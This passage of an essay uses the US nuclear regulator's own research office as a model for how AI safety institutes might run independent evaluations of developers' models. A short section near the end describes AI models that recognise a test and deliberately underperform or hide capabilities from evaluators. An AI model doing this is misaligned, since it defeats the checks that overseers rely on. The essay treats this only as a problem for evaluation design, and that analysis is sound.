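# NRC confirmatory research as a model for AI safety institutes' own evaluations

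## Why the US nuclear regulator has its own research office

Regulators of complex technologies often have to judge safety claims from companies that hold most of the data and employ most of the experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had this problem since it opened in January 1975, and the government institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have it now. Part of the US response for nuclear power was to give the NRC its own research office, which Congress established in the same law that created the agency.

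The NRC is an independent federal agency led by five commissioners. It licenses and inspects nuclear plants and other civilian uses of radioactive material. A company that holds an NRC licence, called a licensee, is responsible for the safety of its plant and must supply the evidence that it is safe. The NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, or research office, runs experiments and computer analyses to check that evidence independently. The NRC calls this confirmatory research.

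An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute within the Department of Commerce. The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. The models come from developers, the companies that train and release them.

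### The Atomic Energy Commission's double duty

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to both encourage the use of nuclear energy and regulate it, according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010). People proposed separate agencies soon afterward. The idea seemed premature at first because there was hardly any industry to regulate, but it no longer did by the early 1970s. In a timeline of its first fifty years, the NRC attributes its founding to widespread criticism of the AEC's dual role as a conflict of interest.

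The AEC's regulatory side was much smaller than its development side. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (June 1974), the agency spent $239 million on nuclear power regulation and civilian reactor development in fiscal year 1969, of which $9 million, or under 4 percent, went to regulation. By 1974 regulation's share had risen to 14 percent. The regulatory division employed about 1,400 of the agency's more than 7,400 people.

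The imbalance was worse in safety research than these figures suggest, because the regulators had no research staff. The 54 people who managed reactor safety research worked on the AEC's development side. They hired outside contractors to do most of the experiments, in laboratories that the AEC owned and its development side ran. A regulator who doubted a company's claim about a reactor therefore had to ask the development side, which promoted nuclear power, for the experiment that might settle it.

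### The dispute over emergency cooling

A dispute over emergency cooling showed the harm this dependence could cause. J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians on the NRC's staff, describe the dispute in the agency's short history of nuclear regulation.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes (a loss-of-coolant accident), the emergency core cooling system has to pump in fresh water quickly or the fuel may melt. Engineers were confident that the containment buildings around the small early reactors would hold even if the fuel melted. But utilities ordered much larger plants in the 1960s, and the manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National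 Laboratory, reported that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach containment if emergency cooling failed. The task force thought such a failure improbable, but protection of the public now depended heavily on a system that engineers had barely tested.

Since the early 1960s, the AEC had planned to test it by building an experimental reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor, to study this kind of accident. The project fell years behind, partly because of weak management and a design change, and partly because the AEC moved money from LOFT and other safety research on existing reactor types to the fast breeder reactor, the new technology it most wanted to develop. The AEC's regulatory staff complained about this, but the agency didn't change course.

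In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran the Semiscale tests, which were preliminary experiments for LOFT. Their electrically heated model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. To their surprise, steam pressure in the vessel blocked the incoming water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

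The model was very different from a real reactor in its size, its design and the channels that guided the water, so the result did not show that emergency cooling would fail in an actual plant. But nobody had expected the result. The methods that engineers used to predict a loss-of-coolant accident had missed a large effect, and much of the case for the safety of commercial plants depended on those methods because there was so little experimental evidence on emergency cooling.

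The AEC handled the news badly. Harold Price, its director of regulation, told a task force to draft a paper on the question within a month. Meanwhile, the agency tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them even from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency. The timing was awkward because utilities were pressing for faster licences and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The commission decided to publish interim criteria for emergency cooling systems before the task force had finished, and Price presented them to the press on 19 June 1971. The criteria in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power.

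The Union of Concerned Scientists, an organisation founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and nuclear critics demanded the shutdown of the 11 plants then operating. Perhaps more damagingly, scientists at the AEC's own national laboratories shared some of these reservations, though not the alarmist language.

The agency then held public hearings, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, with 135 days of sessions and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The testimony was acrimonious and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the value of the interim criteria. In December 1973 the commission announced the final rule, which made what the NRC history describes as small but important revisions to those criteria.

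That history is fairly sympathetic to the regulators. In its account, they took the Semiscale results seriously, allowed for them in the interim criteria and did not believe that existing designs were fundamentally flawed. The AEC lost credibility mainly through haste and secrecy, though disputes over waste heat, radiation limits and waste disposal also hurt it. For the question of research capacity, it matters more that the unwelcome result came from the AEC's own test site. The government already had the laboratories and scientists to test the industry's beliefs about its reactors, but its regulators did not control them. The regulators could not protect LOFT's budget, and an agency that promoted nuclear power decided who would hear of the results.

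### What Congress wrote into section 205

Both energy policy and safety motivated the breakup of the AEC. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted faster licensing of nuclear plants and a single agency for energy research. In a memorandum in the White House file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the budget office listed separating nuclear promotion from safety regulation as the second of the finished bill's three major purposes. The bill became law on 11 October 1974 as the Energy Reorganization Act. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), later part of the Department of Energy, took over the AEC's development work, and the NRC took over regulation.

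The administration's original bill would have left the new regulator to rely on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research, much as before. The Senate Committee on Government Operations objected that this would perpetuate the weaknesses of the old system. It wanted an office that could "independently confirm the safety and security" of commercial reactors, with "considerably more than a skeletal staff of evaluators" reading other people's research. It expected most of the 54 research managers to transfer from the development side.

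The final text is in section 205 of the U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The commissioners appoint the director of the research office, who may report to them directly and whom they can dismiss. The director has two named functions, besides any others the commissioners delegate:

- to develop recommendations for the research that the NRC needs for licensing and related regulation
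- to engage in that research, or to contract for it

The rest of the section mostly covers other agencies' duties to the NRC. ERDA and every other federal agency must cooperate in setting priorities for the research services the NRC requests, and must supply those services, for which the NRC reimburses them. They must also give the NRC information and physical access to their facilities so that it can acquire the expertise its work requires.

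Congress needed to impose these duties because it had left the laboratories with ERDA. The Senate committee valued the laboratories at nearly $10 billion and accepted that the development side had long experience in running them. The NRC would therefore still depend on the promoters' facilities, but the promoters would no longer choose its experiments. The committee wanted ERDA to run LOFT and a fuel-testing facility, also in Idaho, primarily for research that the NRC managed. This compromise gave the NRC a say over priorities that the AEC's regulators had lacked when the breeder drew money away from LOFT.

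In section 201 of the Act, Congress transferred research staff to the NRC "for the purpose of confirmatory assessment" relating to licensing and other regulation. A claim can be confirmed only after someone else has made it and offered evidence, and under the licensing system both are the company's job. A practical argument for this arrangement is that if the regulator produced a reactor's basic design data, it would later have to judge a design based on its own work, which would bring back a version of the AEC's conflict.

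Congress made a similar division for car engines in the same Act. It moved the Environmental Protection Agency's research and development on alternative automotive power systems to ERDA, but excluded "assessment or monitoring for regulatory purposes" from the transfer.

Three years later, on 13 December 1977, Congress added subsection (f), which requires the NRC to prepare a long-term plan for projects to develop new or improved safety systems for nuclear power plants (U.S. Code, *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, 2016). This goes beyond confirmatory research. An agency that plans a better cooling system comes closer to the designer's role and might find it harder to judge the result impartially. However, the subsection requires the NRC only to prepare the plan, not to build anything.

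### Three reasons for the office

**Conflict of interest** is the reason most visible in the documents of 1974. Independent research is a check on two such conflicts, one in government and one in companies. The government had a conflict because one agency, the AEC, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Splitting the AEC removed that conflict from licensing decisions, but under the original bill it would have remained in research, because the people doing the regulator's experiments would still have answered to the agency developing reactors. Companies have a conflict because an applicant that wants a licence has an interest in what its own tests show, and no reorganisation of government can change that.

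A regulator needs expertise to understand what even an honest applicant submits. Senators Edmund Muskie and Jacob Javits made this argument about the Environmental Protection Agency in a May 1974 letter, which the Senate Committee on Government Operations printed in its report. They wrote that being able to "assess" pollution controls was not enough, and that the agency had to take an active part in developing them to understand the problems of particular technologies. The committee reasoned similarly about reactors when it sought access for the NRC's researchers to ERDA's test facility for the fast breeder, long before any company could apply to sell one. It expected early familiarity to expose licensing problems sooner and speed up later approvals, so an industry might accept this argument for regulatory research for its own reasons.

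**Gaps in industry research.** A company studies what it needs for its own licence, which may be less than the regulator needs to know. West, Thomas and Iyengar, who all worked in the NRC's research office and so had a stake in the point, write in *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization to Meet Current and Future Regulatory Challenges* (2014) that industry research supplies much of the information the NRC uses but sometimes doesn't cover an issue broadly or deeply enough. They give the example of reactors that, after a pipe break, have to draw emergency cooling water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building, where debris can clog the screens in front of the pumps. The research office ran small studies to see whether chemical reactions in the water might make the clogging worse, and the results suggested a possible problem. The NRC and the industry then did joint research,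 and the NRC followed it with a larger programme of its own, which raised further questions that the companies had to investigate themselves.

West and colleagues also argue that industry does not always look far enough ahead. The office therefore does what they call forward-looking research, on safety questions that the NRC expects to face within a few years and that companies may not be studying. One of their examples is the operation of reactors beyond 60 years, which the NRC would have to understand before the first licensee asked for permission.

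## How confirmatory research checks a licensee's safety claim

### What counts as confirmatory research

A licensing office requests confirmatory research to meet a stated regulatory need. According to West and colleagues, this research includes experiments and the development of analytical tools that staff use to check a company's analysis. Projects are relatively short and often have a defined product and delivery date.

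Suppose a company claims, based on its own engineers' tests and calculations, that its fuel will stay cool enough after a pipe break. A licensing reviewer checks the application's method against the NRC's rules and asks about gaps, but produces no new data. An inspector checks whether the pumps and valves described in the application are at the plant and work. In confirmatory research, NRC staff or contractors recalculate the fuel temperature with a different computer program, or heat samples of the fuel's metal tubing to find out when it fails. Forward-looking research might instead study a fuel that no company has yet applied to use.

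Throughout the process, the applicant has to show that its plant meets the requirements, so the NRC can refuse a licence without proving that the plant is unsafe. The agency kept to this principle in October 2026, when it finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data from the demonstration reactors of two federal departments. According to the NRC release reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still demonstrate compliance themselves and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own project that could affect safety.

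### The two limits on fuel cladding

Much of the NRC's confirmatory research concerns the loss-of-coolant accident. Reactor fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If the cooling water escapes, the cladding heats up and reacts with steam. A brittle oxide layer grows on its surface, and oxygen spreads into the metal underneath, making it brittle too. Brittle cladding may shatter when the emergency cooling water arrives, and the pellets could then fall into a heap that is hard to cool.

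After its hearings on emergency cooling, the AEC set two limits to prevent this. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The AEC derived both figures from tests on unirradiated cladding, according to *Technical Basis for Revision of Embrittlement Criteria in 10 CFR 50.46* (Sheron, 2008). The limits are in section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations.

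### From a request to a decision

A typical check goes through these steps:

1. A licensing office states what it needs to know.
2. The research office agrees with it on the scope, the product and the schedule before work begins.
3. NRC staff, a national laboratory or a commercial contractor runs an experiment or an independent computer code.
4. The analysts validate any code they use against test data.
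5. Reviewers in both offices, and outside experts for major work, examine the result.
6. The licensing office decides what the result means for the application.

The fourth step, checking the accident code against experiments, often determines how much analysts can trust the result. The code divides the reactor's cooling system into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them over time. Analysts can't break a pipe at a power station to validate it, so they use smaller experimental facilities. They give the code an experiment's starting conditions, run it and compare the output with the measurements. When analysts ran the RELAP5 code against a large-break test, it did well on pressure, flow through the break and peak cladding temperature early in the accident, but it got the slowing of the coolant pumps wrong, so they could trust some of its outputs more than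 others.

The NRC's code also has to be independent of the licensee's. If NRC staff reran the licensee's program with the licensee's inputs, they would catch arithmetic errors but repeat any mistaken assumption about the physics. A separate code makes this less likely. But large accident experiments are expensive and rare, so the NRC and the industry may well validate their codes on the same ones, and two codes can agree because both were validated on data with the same gap.

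The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, explains that companies may use either of two types of model. A conservative model uses assumptions that make the accident look worse than engineers expect. A realistic model is meant to predict what would actually happen, and a company that uses one must account for uncertainty. The NRC accepts a 95 percent probability of staying within the limits.

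### An invented example

Every number in this example except the legal limit is invented. A licensee calculates that the hottest cladding in its reactor would reach 2,050°F after a large pipe break. The legal limit is 2,200°F, so the calculated safety margin is 150°F. The licensing office asks the research office for an independent calculation.

Suppose the NRC's code gives 2,150°F, which is 100°F higher than the licensee's figure. The plant still meets the 2,200°F limit, but the margin has shrunk to 50°F, and the licensing office will want to know why the two figures differ. A conservative model should give a higher temperature than a realistic one. If the licensee used a conservative model and the NRC a realistic one, the higher NRC figure suggests that the licensee's method is less cautious than it should be. If the NRC's analysts think their figure could be off by 80°F either way, their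 range extends to 2,230°F, which is over the limit. The licensing office might still approve the application, but it would have good reason to ask for a better explanation first.

Now suppose the NRC's code gives 2,230°F as its main result. This is 30°F over the limit, but it doesn't prove the licensee wrong. The NRC's analysts would first look for mistakes in their own model. If the discrepancy remained, the licensee would have to resolve it. It could produce test data that support its figure, correct its calculation or change the plant, for example by running the reactor at lower power. In the meantime, the NRC can restrict operation if the licensee's analysis doesn't meet NRC requirements. The licensee can't use a flawed analysis to show compliance, though the NRC points out that the flaw doesn't necessarily mean the emergency cooling is inadequate.

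### The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor

After long delays, the LOFT reactor gave regulators measurements from a working nuclear core. Its operators could open a simulated pipe break while the reactor was running and record the pressure, coolant flow and cladding temperature.

Experiments L2-2 and L2-3 simulated large breaks. Linebarger, of the contractor EG&G Idaho, reported that water rewetted the hot cladding across the whole core, which limited the fuel's maximum temperature. The models had predicted higher temperatures than the instruments recorded. Linebarger's analysis indicated that the same rewetting was likely in a large commercial reactor, so licensing calculations were more conservative than engineers had thought.

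The team ran a harsher test, L2-5, on 16 June 1982. They simulated a complete break in a main coolant pipe, switched off the coolant pumps within a second and delayed the emergency injection, as if the plant had also lost its outside power. The hottest cladding reached 1,078 kelvin (about 1,480°F), about 720°F below the legal limit. The emergency water then covered and cooled the core, and the team found no evidence of core damage.

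These results supported the industry on the point that the Semiscale tests had put in doubt. They weren't conclusive for commercial plants, because LOFT was far smaller and the prediction that a large reactor would rewet came from analysis, not measurement. But they helped the NRC judge how much of the calculated danger came from cautious assumptions. A regulator without such data has to keep all of its cautious assumptions, since it can't tell which are unnecessary. Licensees can therefore also benefit from the regulator's research.

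### Argonne's tests of used cladding

At LOFT, researchers tested the calculations. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, they tested one of the limits that the calculations have to meet.

By the mid-1990s, power companies were running fuel to about twice the burnup (the amount of energy extracted from it) that regulators had expected when they wrote the rule. Foreign experiments had shown that cladding from high-burnup fuel did worse in simulated accidents. To allow for this, the NRC said in a 1998 notice that the 17 percent limit should be reduced by the corrosion already on the cladding, which was a judgement because nobody had direct data.

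The NRC published the Argonne programme's data in July 2008 in *Cladding Embrittlement During Postulated Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*. The researchers tested five alloys, using short samples cut from new cladding, cladding to which they had added hydrogen, and high-burnup rods from commercial reactors. They exposed samples without fuel to steam at 1,000 to 1,200°C, cooled them and squeezed rings of the metal to see whether it was still ductile. They varied the amount of oxidation to find the point at which each material turned brittle. They also heated some longer, pressurised pieces with the fuel still inside. The NRC depended on industry partners for the used rods, but not for the measurements.

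Six types of new cladding turned brittle at between 16 and 20 percent oxidation, which suggests that the AEC's 17 percent limit was about right for the kind of material it had tested. Used cladding turned brittle at much lower levels. One version of the alloy Zircaloy-4 turned brittle at around 16 percent when new but at around 8 percent after long use in a reactor. A licensee with that used cladding could calculate 12 percent oxidation, comply with the limit and still end up with brittle fuel rods.

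The main cause was hydrogen. Cladding corrodes slowly in normal operation and absorbs some of the hydrogen released by corrosion. During an accident, this hydrogen speeds up the embrittlement that oxygen causes. Alloys absorb different shares of the hydrogen, so hydrogen content predicts brittleness better than the corrosion thickness used in the NRC's 1998 notice. The researchers also found that manufacturing details such as surface finish mattered more than an alloy's composition. The rule nevertheless names particular alloys, and the version in force in July 2026, in the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, still covered only Zircaloy and one newer alloy, ZIRLO.

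The tests supported the 2,200°F limit, but they also showed that meeting the legal limits does not guarantee ductile cladding. They did not show that any operating plant was in immediate danger. High-burnup fuel is less reactive, which may offset some of its lower tolerance for oxidation, but Sheron noted that the experiments couldn't show how much.

### Eighteen years without a final rule

Sheron, then director of the research office, recommended in May 2008 that the NRC use the data to revise the rule. The agency asked for public comments that July in its *Notice of Availability and Solicitation of Public Comments*. The French nuclear safety institute IRSN, which had helped fund related tests in Russia, replied that finding appropriate criteria would take more research.

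The proposed rule, section 50.46c, appeared in the Federal Register (2014) on 24 March 2014. In 2016 the staff sent the commissioners a draft final version that would have taken account of the embrittlement findings and covered all fuel designs for ordinary water-cooled reactors. The commissioners did not return it until 11 April 2024, when they told the staff to reconsider it with more attention to risk, alongside related questions about fuel and large pipe breaks.

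The staff included the findings in a much larger proposed overhaul of reactor licensing, which the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July 2026. Licensees that chose to follow a new section, 50.46a, would have to address the embrittlement findings, and in return they could analyse the largest pipe breaks with less conservative assumptions. For these licensees, the 2,200°F figure would move into guidance. Other licensees would stay under the old limits, and the NRC would continue to assess their safety every year and consider whether to add requirements.

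The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed 23 November 2026 as the date for the final rule. In late October, more than 18 years after Sheron's recommendation, the overhaul was still only a proposal. The annual assessments make this delay less alarming than it sounds, but a research office can show that a legal limit is inadequate and still have no power to change it.

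### Clogged cooling-water sumps

The research on chemical reactions and clogged sumps was more of an exchange between regulator and industry. It included joint experiments and ended with further work for the companies. According to West and colleagues, the NRC's results also helped confirm that the research was valid and that its application to clogged sumps was sound.

The NRC may share facilities, costs and data with the industry in joint experiments. To keep its check independent, it interprets the data itself and makes its own regulatory decision. This arrangement is reasonable when both sides need the same expensive measurements, though the NRC also needs a say in which conditions the experiments cover. The 2014 proposal for section 50.46c also addressed debris, with an optional risk-informed method for judging its effect on long-term cooling.

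### Three Mile Island and the accidents nobody was checking

In each of these cases the NRC had a specific claim, limit or suspected problem to examine. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 followed a course that had received much less attention. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, much as a small pipe break would. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misunderstood the reactor's state and cut back the flow, and about half of the core melted.

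The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, criticised a preoccupation with large breaks. People had assumed that a plant able to cope with a large break gave little cause for concern about lesser accidents. A large break happens so fast that the equipment has to respond automatically, whereas a small one can develop slowly, and its outcome can depend on what the operators do.

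The order of experiments at LOFT fits this criticism. L2-2 and L2-3, the early tests with a nuclear core, simulated large breaks. *Experiment Data Report for LOFT Nuclear Small Break Experiment L3-1* (Bayless, Marlow and Averill, 1980), published ten months after the accident, covers the first small-break test with the nuclear core. *Experiment Data Report for LOFT Nuclear Small Break Experiment L3-2* (McCormick-Barger, Carpenter and colleagues, 1980) followed in April 1980 and covers the second test, which simulated the equivalent of a 1-inch rupture in a commercial plant. The order doesn't prove neglect, since a programme has to start somewhere and large breaks were the subject of the AEC's hearings. But the NRC's own Reactor Safety Study had concluded in 1975 that small breaks contributed more to the risk of a core melt than large ones did.

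More of the usual confirmatory research would probably not have prevented the accident. The NRC could have checked the licensee's large-break calculation perfectly without learning anything about a stuck valve. Even a check of a small-break calculation might have missed the problem if both sides assumed that operators would leave the emergency pumps running. A regulator that checks only the claims applicants make will tend to share their view of which accidents matter, so it also needs to research questions they have not raised.

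In April 2006, the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, an international programme that the NRC helps to fund, simulated a loss-of-coolant accident on a piece of fuel rod with a burnup of 91.5 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium. The NRC's limit is 62, averaged over a rod. More than 40 percent of the fuel had crumbled almost to powder, and a large amount escaped through the rupture in the cladding. In a 2008 letter, Sheron judged that the existing limit was probably low enough to prevent significant losses of this kind. But licensees now plan to ask for higher limits, and the NRC already knows from this research what to ask them. If a licensee's calculations show fuel escaping from the rods, the licensee will have to show that water can still cool it.

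## The argument that AI safety institutes need the same capacity

The NRC's history suggests an argument about AI, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers have an interest in favourable results from their own evaluations.
2. Outsiders can't judge those results well without expertise, and they gain much of that expertise by testing models themselves.
3. Mistaken results could harm people other than the developer and its customers.
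4. A public body should therefore do some of the research itself.

Many authors accept some of these steps, and several compare AI oversight with nuclear regulation. But no published work appears to name the NRC's research office, or confirmatory research, as a model for AI safety institutes. Anyone making that comparison has to assemble it from arguments different people made for different purposes.

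### Developers' interest in the result

A developer earns money by releasing models, and an alarming evaluation can delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. These incentives can skew an evaluation even when every published number is accurate, for example if a team has two weeks and picks tests that the model will probably pass.

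On the other hand, a developer also suffers if a dangerous flaw is discovered after release, and it knows its own models better than anyone else does. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which argues for independent evaluation, grants that companies' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and transparent. Nuclear licensees are in a similar position, since a meltdown is a disaster for the company that owns the reactor. But a company that suffers only part of the harm from an accident will tend to accept more risk than the public would, even if it is completely honest.

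There is also some evidence that a second team helps. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that UK AISI and CAISI found safety issues in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. Internal testing had evidently not dealt with these issues, though commercial pressure may not have been the reason, since people with different skills may notice different things.

### Expertise that comes from testing

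*From Principles to Rules* (2024) draws a different conclusion from developers' greater knowledge. It recommends that developers be responsible for working out adequate safety practices, while regulators extract expertise and information from them. This would be cheaper than a public research programme and has some precedent. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine regimes audit companies and reports that public bodies in aviation, life sciences and nuclear cybersecurity learned through continued access to information, which doesn't necessarily require experiments of their own.

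However, a company can only hand over the results of tests that someone has run. The AEC's regulators couldn't have found the Semiscale result by questioning reactor manufacturers more closely, because nobody expected it. Stein and colleagues also warn that the private parties who learn most from internal access may not share what they learn, as with oil companies' climate research. They advise AI safety institutes to build expertise by auditing models.

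The premise is still easy to overstate, because a good reviewer can spot a badly designed test without having run one. But without trying some variations, it is hard to know how much a result depends on the wording of the instructions, the tools given to the model or the scoring method.

### Harm to third parties

How much harm AI could do is uncertain. Stein and colleagues write that it poses catastrophic risks in some scenarios and rather low ones in others. They rated potential harm in other industries using Britain's 2023 National Risk Register, which classed a civil nuclear accident as "catastrophic" but had no entry for advanced AI. A sceptic could say that modelling an AI research body on the nuclear one means assuming a hazard that nobody has established.

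Uncertainty about a hazard is a reason to study it. The AEC planned LOFT in the early 1960s without waiting for a large pipe break at a commercial plant. AI systems have already harmed third parties on a smaller scale. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites recent breaches in which AI agents hacked into government data and leaked users' information. These incidents don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

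### Why a public body?

Even if all three premises are true, they only show that the tester must be independent and expert, and a university or private company could be both. Stein and colleagues make the most detailed case for public involvement. They studied eight US regimes and the EU's oversight of large online platforms, and rated each on "criticality", which combines possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity.

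The study therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in testing AI models for critical risks, especially when testers need sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, most security audits and standard benchmarks. Because the study describes who audits dangerous industries without measuring how well the audits work, it shows what governments tend to do but not that they are right to do it.

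Their nuclear case is the NRC's oversight of cybersecurity at power plants, not reactor safety or the research office. They put the NRC's staff for this work at 40, estimated the number of staff per billion dollars of industry revenue, and applied that ratio to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. This gave between 1,250 and 2,000 staff. They call the result "only a first, simplistic estimate" and note that an industry's size doesn't necessarily match its need for audits.

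The estimate is rough. It starts with 108 NRC staff, assumes that they divided their time equally among all their listed duties, and attributes 36 of them to auditing. It then puts the US market for nuclear cybersecurity at $0.36 billion, partly by dividing a larger market into equal shares. That figure is spending on one kind of protection, whereas the $25 billion is the revenue of the whole AI industry. There also seems to be an arithmetical error, because dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 per billion, not the listed 66.67. The higher ratio would give 2,500 staff, which is outside the estimate's own range.

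The same method gives 600 to 900 staff based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. None of these figures is a reliable target.

Stein and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that a large jurisdiction needs hundreds of staff, depends less on any single ratio. They counted people who collect and judge evidence but not those who develop the methods, which is the more important gap for a comparison with the research office.

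### Other nuclear comparisons

In *When code isn’t law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) start from the expert agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power. They argue that governments should adapt this model rather than discard it, although regulators can't directly analyse deep-learning systems or audit them for compliance as they could earlier technologies. They favour licensing, compulsory disclosures about training data and models, formal verification of how systems behave, and the capacity to intervene rapidly. They also want policymakers to support research into provably safe AI designs. Such research aims to improve the product, which is mostly the kind of work Congress gave to ERDA rather than the NRC.

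Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, ranked US federal agencies to find useful case studies for AI regulation. The NRC ranked in the 98th percentile overall. It was in the 88th for expertise, measured by the share of employees with doctorates, and the 48th for enforcement, measured by large fines against major companies. They say the ranking is neither an endorsement nor definitive. None of their measures covers whether an agency runs its own experiments.

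*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature concerns weapons, arms races and international agreements. A smaller, newer group of works concerns domestic safety regulation, and some of them treat the NRC's structure and powers as a possible blueprint. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for example as a source of cautionary lessons. The NRC's long delay in acting on its cladding research could be one such lesson.

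The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes a research institution with the RAND Corporation as its precedent. RAND's researchers developed concepts for nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and second-strike capability. The new institution would have about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year to develop similar concepts for AI governance, which is very different work from checking a company's test results.

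### A biological-task example

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives little help with a dangerous biological task. It asked volunteers without specialist training to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Of those who used the model, 14 percent produced a workable plan, compared with 10 percent of those who used only a search engine. (The example and all its numbers are invented.)

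An institute could rerun the test with the same model, instructions and scoring. Similar figures would make it less likely that a scoring mistake or an unusual group of volunteers explains the original result. But the rerun will repeat any flaw in the design, such as giving the volunteers too little time. The institute also needs the developer's materials. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework promised to release key evaluation materials but didn't require third parties to replicate the results.

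The institute could instead **build a different test**. Suppose it gives volunteers three weeks instead of an afternoon, connects the model to scientific software and removes safeguards that a determined user might get around, and 35 percent succeed with the model compared with 12 percent without it. This is the closest equivalent to the NRC running its own accident code. The different result wouldn't prove the developer wrong, because the two tests used different conditions. But the developer would have to explain why its conditions were realistic, or strengthen its safeguards. Such tests could take a lot of labor. Stein and colleagues consulted 11 specialists, whose estimates for expert adversarial testing of one high-risk model in the near future ranged from 10 to 100 people working for a month.

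Neither test measures whether a good plan leads to real harm. Researchers could have the volunteers carry out the harmless procedure in a laboratory and check whether those with better plans had more success. If hands-on skill turned out to be the main obstacle, even the 35 percent figure would be less worrying. The developer's reassuring report would be much harder to accept if good plans usually led to success. Researchers can't ethically test the dangerous procedure, so they would still have to judge how well the harmless one stands in for it.

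This last kind of research, which resembles Argonne's tests of the legal limit on cladding, may be the kind that AI most lacks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that many existing evaluations focus on eliciting capabilities, often through benchmark scores. A developer has limited reason to pay for research on what the scores predict, because its competitors would also benefit from the results.

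### AI has no reactor physics

The same physical laws apply in a test facility and in a plant, so NRC analysts can estimate the cladding temperature in a plant where no accident has happened. No comparable laws connect a model's score on one task with its behaviour on another. Judge and colleagues write that the behaviour of these systems emerges unpredictably from training. An institute therefore has no equivalent of the NRC's independent accident code.

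This is a good argument against the closest version of the analogy, in which an institute would calculate a model's risk itself, but a weaker one against independent experiments. The Semiscale result surprised engineers who already had equations for water and steam, and Argonne's findings also came from experiments. AI researchers can also experiment without a complete theory, but their results will probably generalise less well. Argonne could draw conclusions about an alloy from short samples, whereas a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

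### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, for example by performing worse than it can, whereas zirconium reacts with steam the same way in a laboratory as in a power plant. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that if a model can conceal capabilities from evaluators, mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient. The developer and the institute could then get the same reassuring result and both be wrong, as can happen with two accident codes.

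Developers' own tests have this problem too, so it doesn't justify relying on them, but it does change what an institute should study. Researchers could compare a model's behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial settings, or examine its internal activity. Either approach would require much more access than rerunning a set of questions, and might still miss some concealment.

### Research that arrives too late

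Kalkar and colleagues point out that one-off checks become outdated as systems change, so evaluators need to reassess a model when its developer updates it. Nuclear research has moved much more slowly than that would require. If an institute took as long as the NRC has taken over its cladding rule, nobody would still be using the models by the time it finished its work on them.

Most of that delay came after the experiments, though, while the NRC was deciding how to respond to the results. Research on test methods may also stay useful for longer than a result about a particular model. If written plans are a poor guide to laboratory success, that could remain true for the next few models, although researchers would need to check. How quickly an institute can test a particular model depends partly on preparation. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have given outside evaluators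 very little time. An institute with staff, computers and tests already in place could do more in that time than one that had to commission each study from scratch.

### Private verifiers

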